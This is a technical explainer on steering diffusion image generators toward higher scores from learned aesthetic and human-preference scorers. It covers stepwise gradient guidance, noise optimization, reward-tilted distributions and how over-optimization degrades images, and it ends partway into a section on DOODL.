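# Exploiting learned aesthetic and human-preference scorers through diffusion guidance

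## How diffusion models make images and how learned scorers rate them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A scorer, or reward model, is a network that takes a finished image, sometimes with its text prompt, and outputs one number that predicts how people would judge the image. Both networks are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change at any point in generation would affect the score. This calculation, called the gradient, can be used to steer the diffusion model towards images the scorer rates highly without retraining the model. Stepwise guidance uses the gradient in the update at each denoising step. Noise optimization uses it to change the starting noise and leaves the updates as they were.

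The score only estimates human judgement and is based on a limited set of images. Under strong steering, it can keep rising while the images get worse: colours become oversaturated, bodies and objects distort, different prompts produce the same look, or the picture no longer matches the prompt. Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open generator from 2022, and it is unclear how much of it applies to newer generators.

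### From noise to image

Training starts from existing images. The training program picks an image x₀ and a noise level t, draws Gaussian noise ε (independent values from the same bell curve) and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t shrinks and σ_t grows with t, so that at the highest level, T, almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, define the training objective as minimizing the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.

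A network that does this well has also learned where plausible images lie. At each noise level the noisy images follow some probability density p_t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x), points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest, and dividing the network's noise prediction by −σ_t gives an estimate of it. (Papers on diffusion usually call this log-density gradient the "score function", which has nothing to do with the numbers that scorers output.) Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, described the addition of noise as a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion with a random term, and generated images by solving the matching equation backwards in time. The backward equation has a single unknown, the log-density gradient, as *The Principles of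 Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, and an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with no random term passes through the same distribution at every noise level. In the notation of Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, the two are

ODE: dx = [f(t) x − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt

SDE: dx = [f(t) x − g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw

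The noise schedule determines f and g, and dw is fresh Gaussian noise. The SDE pulls twice as hard towards probable images as the ODE does, and the fresh noise offsets the extra pull.

In practice a program approximates either equation in a limited number of discrete steps. DDIM, the sampler in Tang and colleagues' experiments, shows what one step involves. The network predicts the noise in x_t, and subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the finished image,

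x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t

where ε_θ is the predicted noise. The estimate is very blurry at first and sharpens as the steps proceed. The sampler then mixes noise back in, slightly less than before, to reach x_{t−1}. A setting called η determines where this noise comes from. At η = 0 the sampler reuses the network's own prediction and follows the ODE; at η = 1 part of the noise is a new random draw z_t, as in the SDE.

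A text encoder processes the prompt, and the denoising network takes the encoder's output as an extra input at every step. Generators usually strengthen the prompt's effect by running the network with and without the prompt and amplifying the difference between the two results. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, does not use a scorer, and its strength is set separately from the weight on a scorer's gradient.

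Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this approach. A learned autoencoder compresses images into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, which keeps what a viewer would notice. The diffusion model runs only on latents, which takes much less computation, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Decoder designs are still changing, and *PiD* (2026) mentions that DALL-E 3 uses a second diffusion model as its decoder. Most scorers take pixels, so the gradient of a score has to pass back through the decoder to reach the sampler.

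The sampler takes many steps, but together they form one function from noise to image. Tang and colleagues write it as x₀ = M_θ(z), where θ stands for the network's weights. In the ODE version, z is the starting noise x_T. In the SDE version, z also contains the fresh noise added at every step, which makes roughly 50 times as many random numbers with the 50 steps that Tang and colleagues use. In both versions, z and the prompt together determine the image exactly.

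Changing either the function or its input can then raise an image's score. Stepwise guidance changes the function by adding a term to each step, and reward fine-tuning changes it by altering θ. Noise optimization keeps M_θ fixed and searches for a better z. Differentiating through the whole function is possible but takes a lot of memory. Ren and colleagues report about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for training Stable Diffusion 1.4 through 50 steps on one image at a time. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids the long chain of steps by using distilled generators such as SD-Turbo, which learned to do in one step what Stable Diffusion 2.1 does in many.

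### The scorers

Most common scorers start from CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder from OpenAI that place an image and a fitting caption close together in a shared feature space. Researchers often use CLIPScore, the similarity between an image's features and its prompt's features, to check whether the image still matches the prompt. CLIPScore only weakly predicts which of two images people will prefer.

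The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest of the learned scorers. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a linear model that uses CLIP ViT-L/14 image features to predict how much people said they liked an image, from 1 to 10. It was trained on ratings of 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs. Larger networks had slightly lower prediction error, but the team chose the linear model because they subjectively preferred its rankings. The model doesn't take the prompt as input, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a bridge. Because the model is linear, an image scores higher the further its features lie along one fixed direction in CLIP's feature space, whatever else the image contains.

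This predictor also helped select the training data for the generator that most experiments steer. LAION used it to choose 600 million captioned images with a predicted rating of 5 or more, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1 on that subset. Steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION predictor therefore pushes its images further toward the high predicted ratings for which its training images were selected.

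Preference models take the prompt as input and learn from choices between images made for the same prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses rankings by trained annotators, who ordered between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts. These rankings gave 136,892 compared pairs. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a collection of what users had made with Stable Diffusion. The model consists of BLIP, a vision-language model that combines text and image features through cross-attention, and a small network on top that outputs the score. It overfitted quickly, so the team froze part of BLIP.

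PickScore is a CLIP ViT-H/14 model fine-tuned on the preferences of people who were making images for themselves. To collect these preferences, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web application that showed users two images for their prompt, recorded which they preferred (or a tie) and replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set contains 583,747 judgements by 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at different strengths of classifier-free guidance. Users usually preferred strong guidance (a scale of 9) to weak (a scale of 3), so the data is already skewed towards the look of heavily guided images. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often scores the prettier image higher where plain CLIP does not, sometimes at the expense of matching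 the prompt.

HPSv2 fine-tunes the same CLIP model on a broader set. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports collecting 798,090 choices by paid annotators on 433,760 images. The training images came from CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and a set of real photographs. The test images came from nine generators and the same photographs. The team used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contained "artstation" and about 15% named the same illustrator.

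The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly. Wu and colleagues measured this on the ImageReward and HPD v2 test sets, where guessing gets 50%. Kirstain and colleagues measured it on Pick-a-Pic, where guessing gets 56.8% because of half points for ties.

| Scorer | Network | Input | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
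| LAION aesthetic predictor | linear model on CLIP ViT-L/14 | image | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | ViT-H/14 | image and prompt | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | image and prompt | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | image and prompt | 62.9 | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | image and prompt | 65.7 | – | 83.3 |
| One person predicting another | – | image and prompt | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |

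PickScore and HPSv2 match or beat a human judge on their own test sets, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Kirstain and colleagues stress that the human judges for Pick-a-Pic were the researchers' friends and coworkers, who did not know what the original user had in mind. On the HPD v2 test set, a predictor that ignores the prompt gets 76.8% of the choices right, probably because the test compares strong generators with weak ones. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Steering involves the harder comparisons, between images that are all fairly good, where people agree about two-thirds of the time.

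Some of that disagreement is a real difference in taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate scorers to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded comparisons, while a general scorer can at best learn the average preference.

Many newer scorers replace CLIP with a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several. UnifiedReward analyses an image before scoring it, LLaVA-Reward learns from pairs as older preference models do, and DeQA and RewardDance derive the score from the probability that the language model assigns to particular answer words. Hong, Kao and colleagues also built their own scorer, ArtifactReward, because none of the eight existing scorers they tested reliably gave malformed images lower scores. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter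 model, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) instead turns the diffusion model itself into a scorer that reads noisy latents without decoding them. This scorer is still trained on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons from 2023.

### What a scorer learns from pairs

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the results of pairwise contests into ratings. Write s(p, x) for the score of image x under prompt p. The probability that a person prefers image 1 to image 2 is then the logistic function of the score difference:

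P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(p, x₁) − s(p, x₂)]))

Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring image 73% and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P over the recorded pairs, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. PickScore's target for a tie is 50%.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for images made from the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the training gives no reason to think that equal scores under two different prompts mean equal quality.

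The loss also depends only on the images in the training pairs. Two networks that give those images the same scores have the same loss, even if they disagree widely about an image no annotator judged, such as a neon-coloured portrait with six fingers on each hand. The score of such an image depends on how the network extrapolates. The gradient, which steering uses, is even less constrained, because human choices between whole images provide almost no information about how the score should change when one image's pixels shift slightly in a direction that no pair covers. The training pairs described above are drawn from photographs and the ordinary output of a handful of generators, not from images that someone had already optimized against a scorer.

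Early in denoising, the estimate x̂₀ is too blurry to resemble the clear images on which scorers were trained. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* calls scorers' predictions at this stage unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that, over 40 denoising steps, ImageReward's scores were uniformly low for the first 15 or so, and good and bad generations became clearly distinguishable only after about 30.

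Even on familiar images, a scorer combines several qualities that often conflict into one number. In nearly half of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, the image the user chose has the lower LAION aesthetic score, and in around 40% it has the lower CLIPScore. In over 70%, it scores lower on at least one of the two. A preference model fitted to such data learns how to weigh looks against fidelity to the prompt, and an optimizer can raise the score through whichever is easier to improve.

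### The reward-tilted distribution and reward hacking

A standard way to say what steering should achieve is to take the base model, the generator before any steering, and reweight its images by their scores:

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z

This is the reward-tilted distribution, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets the strength of the optimization. A smaller β means stronger optimization. If one image scores two points more than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

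The same distribution is the answer to an optimization problem that Tang and colleagues give as the usual formulation in reinforcement learning. Among all distributions p, find the one that maximizes

E_p[s(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average score of images from p. The second penalizes p for moving away from the base model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over images from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under p and its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, grows as p concentrates on images that the base model rarely makes, and is infinite if p makes images that the base model cannot make. Solving the definition of p* for s(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first part does not depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero,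 exactly when p = p*, so p* is the solution.

p* can be unsafe even though it is the right answer to this problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 images from the base model has a flaw that wrongly raises its score by two points, and that all images would otherwise score the same. At β = 1, the flawed images make up 0.07% of the tilted distribution. At β = 0.2, they make up 69%. The sampling is exact in both cases, so the failure comes entirely from the scorer's rare mistake and the strength of the optimization.

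Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. People also commonly use the term when a score rises but the quality it should measure stays the same. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds by cause. In the first kind, an undertrained scorer gives high scores to images that are hardly distinguishable from what the base model already makes. The flawed images in the example above are also a case of scorer error, since the base model makes them without steering. In the second kind, which Tang and colleagues call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimized image has left the base model's distribution. This can happen even when the scorer is perfectly accurate.

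Their demonstration uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt "black duck" and a reward equal to the average brightness of the pixels. After 50 gradient steps on the noise, the duck is white. The reward measured brightness correctly throughout. Pictures of white ducks are ordinary, so this one is off-distribution only relative to its prompt. A clearer example is a small model that Tang and colleagues trained to place points on a ring. With a reward that favours a spot outside the ring, every sample had left the ring after 1,000 steps.

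The two kinds need different remedies. A better scorer corrects misjudgements of ordinary images but would not have kept the duck black. A penalty such as the KL term keeps the output close to the base model, but it still allows the overrated images that the base model already makes. The two kinds can also reinforce each other, because an image far from anything the base model makes is usually also far from the scorer's training pairs, so its score is an extrapolation.

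## Adding the scorer's gradient at each denoising step

Stepwise guidance is meant to draw images from the reward-tilted distribution p*. The sampler's only unknown is the log-density gradient at each noise level, so the task is to find how the tilt changes that gradient.

### The exact correction and its usual substitute

Noise mixes with an image in the same way whether the image comes from the base model or from p*. The density of a noisy image x_t under the tilt is therefore its density under the base model times an average over all the finished images x₀ that could lie behind it:

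p*_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) · E[exp(s(x₀)/β) | x_t] / Z

Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant Z and separates the two factors:

∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(s(x₀)/β) | x_t]

The network already estimates the first term. The second term is the ideal correction, the gradient of the log of the expected exponentiated score of the finished image. The expectation covers every image that x_t could still become, so estimating it directly would take many complete runs of the sampler at every step.

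Most methods make two simplifications, which Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, sets out. The first replaces the log of the expected exponentiated score by the expected score divided by β. This is accurate when the scores of the possible images differ little compared with β, so it gets worse as the optimization gets stronger. The second replaces the average score of the possible images by the score of the average image. For that average it uses the one-step estimate from DDIM, x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t. With a perfectly trained network, x̂₀ equals the mean of all finished images given x_t, a result known as Tweedie's formula. With D for the decoder, p for the prompt and λ_t for the guidance weight, the guided step is

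x_{t−1} = step(x_t) + λ_t ∇_{x_t} s(p, D(x̂₀(x_t)))

where step(x_t) is the ordinary, unguided update. In one guided step, the decoder turns x̂₀ into pixels and the scorer rates them. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of the score back through the scorer, the decoder and the denoising network to x_t. The sampler takes its usual step and adds the gradient times λ_t. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write the same update for recent flow-matching generators, which predict a velocity v instead of the noise. There the estimate is x̂₀ = x_t − t·v, with t running from 1 (pure noise) to 0. In theory λ_t follows from β and the noise schedule, but in practice people tune it separately for each scorer.

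At high noise, x̂₀ is blurry because it averages many different images compatible with x_t, and the score's gradient at this average can be wrong. Suppose every finished image is a single number, either −1 or +1, and the score is x². All finished images then score 1, so the correct guidance is zero. But if x̂₀ is 0.2, the slope of x² there is 0.4, and guidance pushes the sample towards +1 even though −1 scores just as well.

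Kim gives the general form of this error. The gradient of the expected score is proportional to the covariance between x₀ and s(x₀) across the possible images. The one-step method computes this covariance with s replaced by its linear approximation at x̂₀, so it misses any curvature in the score over the range of possible images. The error is zero if the score is linear in x₀, and it vanishes late in denoising, when the possible images are all much alike. The LAION predictor is linear in CLIP's features, but those are a complicated function of the pixels, so the predictor is not linear in x₀. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Kim measured how much a single guided step raised the HPSv2 score and found less than half as much gain at high noise as at low noise. The guidance is thus least accurate during the high-noise steps, which determine the image's composition.

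### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows what the base model contributes. Let finished images be points in a plane, and let the base model draw them from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance diag(1, 0.01), so the standard deviation is 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The vertical direction represents a change that the base model's images hardly ever show, such as saturation well outside the usual range. Let the score be x₁ + 5x₂, so its gradient is (1, 5) everywhere, and write λ for 1/β.

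The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/0.02 + λ(x₁ + 5x₂))

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with mean (λ, 0.05λ) and the same covariance as before. The raw gradient points almost entirely along the thin direction, but the tilt moves the mean 20 times as far horizontally as vertically, because each component of the gradient is multiplied by the prior's variance in that direction.

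For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. Here it is ½(λ² + 0.25λ²) = 0.625λ². At λ = 1 the divergence is 0.625 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the mean has moved one standard deviation horizontally and half of one vertically. Points this far out are still common under the base model. At λ = 10 the divergence is 62.5 nats, and the mean has moved ten standard deviations horizontally and five vertically. A typical sample from the tilted model is then about 10²⁷ times less probable under the base model than under the tilted one. The prior reduces movement in the thin direction by the same factor at every λ, so a large enough λ always overcomes this damping.

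Following the raw gradient, which ignores the prior, is worse still. At λ = 1, the exact tilt raises the average score by 1.25 points, with a KL divergence from the prior of 0.625 nats. Moving the mean along the raw gradient for the same gain puts it at about (0.05, 0.24), 2.4 standard deviations out in the thin direction, and the divergence is 2.9 nats.

With a Gaussian base model and a linear score, the one-step estimate gives the exact correction. The damping comes from backpropagation through the denoising network, which multiplies the score's gradient by the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to x_t. When image and noise have equal weight (α = σ ≈ 0.71), that derivative is 0.71 horizontally and 0.014 vertically, so (1, 5) becomes (0.71, 0.07). Near the end of sampling, almost no noise is left and the derivative is close to 1 in both directions, so (1, 5) stays nearly unchanged. In the exact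 theory, the correction still shrinks, because it shifts x̂₀ by λ(σ_t²/α_t) times the gradient, which goes to zero with the noise. A sampler that holds λ_t constant to the last step doesn't shrink the correction in this way.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) prove a stricter version of this result. They assume that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In the example above, this means reducing the thin direction's variance from 0.01 to zero. They compare two ways of adding a gradient.

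Naive guidance evaluates the score's gradient at the noisy image and adds it directly. Guo and colleagues show that this damages the structure of the samples. They consider a linear score whose gradient is perpendicular to the subspace, a particular noise schedule, and a guidance weight that stays above some b₀ after an initial period. The finished samples are then displaced from the subspace, on average, by more than e^(−5/2) b₀ (about 0.08 b₀) times the gradient. The guidance keeps pushing the samples off the subspace even though the denoising network pulls them back.

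The alternative takes the gradient through the forward prediction, which is their name for the one-step estimate. With g for the score's gradient, y for a target score and b(t) for a positive weight, the added term is

G(x_t, t) = −b(t) ∇_{x_t} (y − g·E[x₀ | x_t])²

They prove that this term always lies inside the subspace, for any distribution of data on it and any g. As in the worked example, this is because the derivative of the average image removes any component along which the data do not vary. The squared form also weakens the push as the predicted score approaches y. In a simulation with 16-dimensional data embedded in 64 dimensions, samples made with naive guidance had a much larger component outside the subspace.

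The guarantee requires the exact conditional mean, which a trained network only approximates. It also assumes that the data fill a flat subspace, which real images do not. Finally, it concerns only direction. A subspace extends without limit, so a sample can stay inside it and still end up ten standard deviations from anything in the training data.

A second theorem deals with distance, under further assumptions. The score must be concave and smooth, and the denoising network must be a linear function of its input, which amounts to modelling the data as Gaussian. The procedure generates a batch, measures the score's gradient at the batch average, generates again with that gradient, and repeats. Guo and colleagues show that the average of the output converges to near the point that maximizes

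f(x) − (κ/2) · (distance of x from the training mean, in standard deviations)²

where f is the score and κ must be larger than a constant that measures how sharply f curves. The penalty is heaviest in directions where the training data vary least. They conclude that guidance alone cannot reach the highest possible score, because the base model always holds it back. For a linear score, though, the curvature is zero, so κ can be as close to zero as one likes, and the optimum runs off to infinity just as the mean did in the example. Learned scorers are not concave either, so the theorem explains the mechanism without promising anything about PickScore.

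In their image experiment, they guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a ResNet-18 image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. The score rose with each iteration and levelled off, at a higher value when the target y was larger. The images changed from photorealistic scenes with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylized ones. Because a random scorer doesn't measure anything people want, the experiment can't show that the scorer overrated these images. It does show that guidance through the forward prediction can change the whole look of an image to raise the value of an arbitrary function.

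### From Universal Guidance to multi-step estimates

Earlier guidance methods relied on a classifier trained on noisy images. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), published in 2022 for restoring damaged images, removed that requirement by evaluating the guiding function at the predicted clean image, x̂₀. *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that this lets any differentiable function of clean images guide sampling, but requires backpropagating through the denoising network. Several methods from 2023 applied the idea to style, faces, text and beauty.

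*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) observes that an off-the-shelf network gives no meaningful guidance on noisy inputs. Its "forward guidance" is the one-step method described above, and an optional second stage, "backward guidance", works on the estimate x̂₀ directly. As *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023) describes this stage, the program takes several gradient steps on x̂₀ to get an improved image x̂₀′, then replaces the predicted noise with (x_t − α_t x̂₀′)/σ_t, the value that makes x̂₀′ consistent with the current x_t. These gradient steps do not pass through the denoising network, so the damping in the worked example does not apply to them.

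FreeDoM, also from 2023, uses the one-step estimate too and relies on a procedure called time travel (recurrence in Universal Guidance). After each guided step, the sampler adds fresh noise to return to the previous noise level, then repeats the step a few times. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* that simply adding a guidance term can cause artifacts, which time travel is meant to reduce. Each repeat gives the denoising network another chance to correct errors introduced by the gradient.

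Loss-guided diffusion (LGD) treats the guiding function as a probability. According to *Guided Diffusion by Optimized Loss Functions on Relaxed Parameters* (2026), which applies LGD to materials design, LGD replaces the measurement likelihood that DPS needs with exp(−loss), for any loss. With the loss set to −s/β, this is the exponentiated score in the ideal correction. LGD also has a Monte Carlo version, which averages over several random guesses at the finished image instead of relying on x̂₀ alone. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) distinguishes LGD from Universal Guidance and FreeDoM by this averaging.

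Pan and colleagues instead improved the estimate. Their symplectic adjoint guidance runs the sampler ahead from x_t for n coarse steps, usually four or five, and scores the resulting image. This image is much sharper than x̂₀. Ordinary backpropagation through those steps would have to store every intermediate state. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a second equation that carries the gradient back from the finished image to x_t, and a symplectic solver keeps errors from the coarse steps from accumulating in the gradient. With n = 1, the method reduces to FreeDoM. Pan and colleagues apply guidance only in the middle of sampling, because the earliest states contain little information about the final image and the last ones can hardly change it.

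Pan and colleagues tested aesthetic improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a loss based on a weighted combination of the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, where lower is better. The base model's loss was 9.71, FreeDoM's was 9.18 and their own method's was 8.17. DOODL, which optimizes the starting noise, got 9.78, slightly worse than no steering. The comparison used ten prompts, with one image each, and measured the same loss that the guidance minimized. It shows that a better estimate optimizes the scorers better. It did not measure whether people would prefer the images, although Pan and colleagues saw more detail and richer colour in them.

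Their style experiments show the side effects more clearly. The goal was to match a reference picture's texture, measured by a style loss, and CLIPScore was used to check whether the image still fitted the prompt.

| Method | Style loss (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidance | 805 | 23.02 |
| FreeDoM | 482.7 | 22.37 |
| Symplectic adjoint guidance | 386.6 | 23.51 |

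The multi-step estimate did best on both measures. Pan and colleagues report that with n = 1 the content was distorted even though the style was less pronounced, so some distortion under guidance comes from a bad gradient rather than the objective. But when they raised the guidance weight step by step with n = 1 and n = 3, the images had severe artifacts once the weight became too large, so a better gradient does not prevent all damage to the image.

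### When guidance fails to raise the score

Tang and colleagues used LGD to guide Stable Diffusion 1.5 with human-preference scorers, but the scores fell. The average LAION aesthetic score was 5.367 without guidance, 5.340 with LGD averaging over 10 random samples, and 5.224 with LGD averaging over 100. HPSv2 fell from 0.278 to 0.276 and 0.271, respectively, and PickScore from 21.11 to 21.01 and 21.09. They attribute the failure to the gradient, which they call noisy and imprecise, and argue that it can't be estimated without generating the complete image.

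That last claim is too strong. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, which both use the one-step estimate, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an aesthetic predictor and 40 prompts. The average score rose from 6.27 to 8.13 with Universal Guidance and to 8.74 with FreeDoM. The two experiments differ in guidance method, model version and prompts, so we can't tell from them why LGD failed. Time travel may have helped, since it multiplies the number of guided steps. The guidance weight also matters, and the paper notes that one-step methods need it tuned carefully because the blurry estimates make a neural scorer's gradients unstable.

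The LGD result alone does not show that the LAION predictor is hard to exploit or that stepwise guidance is a safe way to use it. An optimizer that fails to raise the score never reaches the images that the scorer overrates, so its results cannot show whether such images exist. Tang and colleagues raised the same predictor's score much further on the same generator by optimizing the noise. A claim that some form of guidance avoids reward hacking should therefore come with evidence that the score rose substantially.

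### Better gradients at lower cost

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to get a more accurate gradient, or the same gradient with less computation. Shortcut Diffusion Optimization, by Dou and colleagues, takes the second approach. It optimizes a noisy latent or the network's weights instead of adding a term at each step, but it is relevant to every method that needs a gradient through the sampler. Dou and colleagues write the finished image as the starting noise minus the sum of all the sampler's updates. To get the gradient for a latent at one step, their method backpropagates through the network at that step only and treats all later network outputs as constants. This avoids the long product of derivatives that makes full backpropagation slow.

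On a latent diffusion model, the approximation took 1.9 seconds to compute one gradient, against 17.1 and 27.2 seconds for two methods of full backpropagation, and used at least a third less memory. It is provably close to the true gradient if the sampler's updates depend only weakly on one another. Dou and colleagues found that in fine-tuning runs with full backpropagation, gradient size grew sharply with the number of steps, which may be why the approximation scored slightly higher on the aesthetic predictor (9.13, against 8.96 and 9.02).

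Another experiment used the shortcut to change the starting noise of images from a diffusion model so that a ResNet-50 classifier would mislabel them, with a tight limit on how far the noise could move. It succeeded for 96% of 1,179 images, while the two full-backpropagation methods succeeded for about 52%. It also changed the images less. The classifier was the same in all three cases, so the lower rates came from weaker optimization. Although the target was a classifier and not a preference model, the same explanation applies to LGD's flat scores.

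Other methods replace the blurred estimate. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) uses a flow map, a network trained to jump directly from one noise level to another along the sampler's ODE. A jump to the end gives the scorer a realistic finished image instead of an average. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) builds a guidance method for few-step generation on the same idea. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) describes that method as alternating flow-map steps with steps along the scorer's gradient. Both approaches require a trained flow map for the generator.

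Kim's *VaLoP* keeps the ordinary generator but needs a second network that predicts the finished image's score from a noisy latent. This network is also inaccurate at high noise, because it is trained on images from a dataset and not from the generator. VaLoP therefore takes one trial step to a less noisy state, predicts the score there, and backpropagates the gradient through the generator to the current state. HPSv2 and PickScore rose most when the trial step went to between 60% and 80% of the current noise level. Scores were lower with no trial step, which is ordinary guidance by the second network, and with a step all the way to zero noise, which is the one-step method.

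Jeon and Kim's RadAG reduces the computation needed for guidance on a current generator, FLUX.2-klein. It computes the score's gradient with respect to the attention weights in one late block of the network and changes those weights to lower the score. It then moves the sampler away from this worse prediction, much as classifier-free guidance moves away from the prediction without the prompt. Backpropagation stops at that block, which makes the pass through the generator more than six times as fast as in DPS. With PickScore and an aesthetic scorer, RadAG reached the highest target score in every setting and took 30–65% less time than the other scorer-based methods.

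The main image results for VaLoP and RadAG are gains in the same score that the guidance optimizes, so they are evidence that the methods optimize more effectively, but they don't show how much of the gain people would see. Dou and colleagues report reward hacking only when they used the shortcut to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images lost diversity, most noticeably when the aesthetic score was the target. When they steered single images, they reported higher aesthetic scores and showed attractive examples, but did not count artifacts as the score rose. The severe artifacts that Pan and colleagues reported at large guidance weights are still the more direct warning, though they came from a style loss on Stable Diffusion, not from a preference model on a newer generator.

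## Optimizing the starting noise against a scorer

Noise optimization runs the sampler to the end before computing any gradient, so the scorer rates a finished image and not a blurry estimate. With the generator M_θ frozen, the problem is to find the noise z that maximizes

s(p, M_θ(z, p))

starting from an ordinary random draw of z.

### One iteration

In one iteration, the program runs the sampler from z to the final latent, decodes the latent into pixels and scores the image. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the score back through the scorer, the decoder and every denoising step, last step first, until it reaches z. The program then updates the noise,

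z_new = z + ℓ ∇_z s(p, M_θ(z, p))

where ℓ is the step size, and generates a new image from z_new. It repeats this tens or hundreds of times for a single image. Stepwise guidance normally needs only one run of the sampler, so noise optimization takes much longer.

In return, the gradient is computed from the score of the image the user will see. In the earlier example with two possible images, −1 and +1, and the score x², stepwise guidance went wrong because it scored their average. Noise optimization scores either −1 or +1. Both score 1, so a small change to the noise doesn't change the score, and the gradient is correctly zero.

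The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the generator changes the gradient. The base model draws points with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the score is x₁ + 5x₂. An ODE sampler turns the noise (z₁, z₂) into the point (z₁, 0.1z₂). As a function of the noise, the score is therefore z₁ + 0.5z₂, and its gradient is (1, 0.5). One update moves the noise by ℓ(1, 0.5) and the point by ℓ(1, 0.05). Gradient ascent on the point itself would move it by ℓ(1, 5), so optimizing the noise instead makes the vertical movement a hundred times smaller.

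After n updates, every point has moved by nℓ(1, 0.05). This is exactly the shift of the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1/(nℓ), so the number of updates sets the strength of the optimization. The procedure doesn't limit how far off-distribution the points can move. With a learned scorer, the two no longer match exactly, because gradient ascent moves each image towards a nearby peak of the score, while sampling from p* would keep the images spread out according to their probability.

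### Backpropagating through 50 steps

DOODL (Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents) introduced noise optimization to diffusion models. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. Their main obstacle was memory, because ordinary backpropagation needs close to a terabyte to store the intermediate results of all 50 steps.

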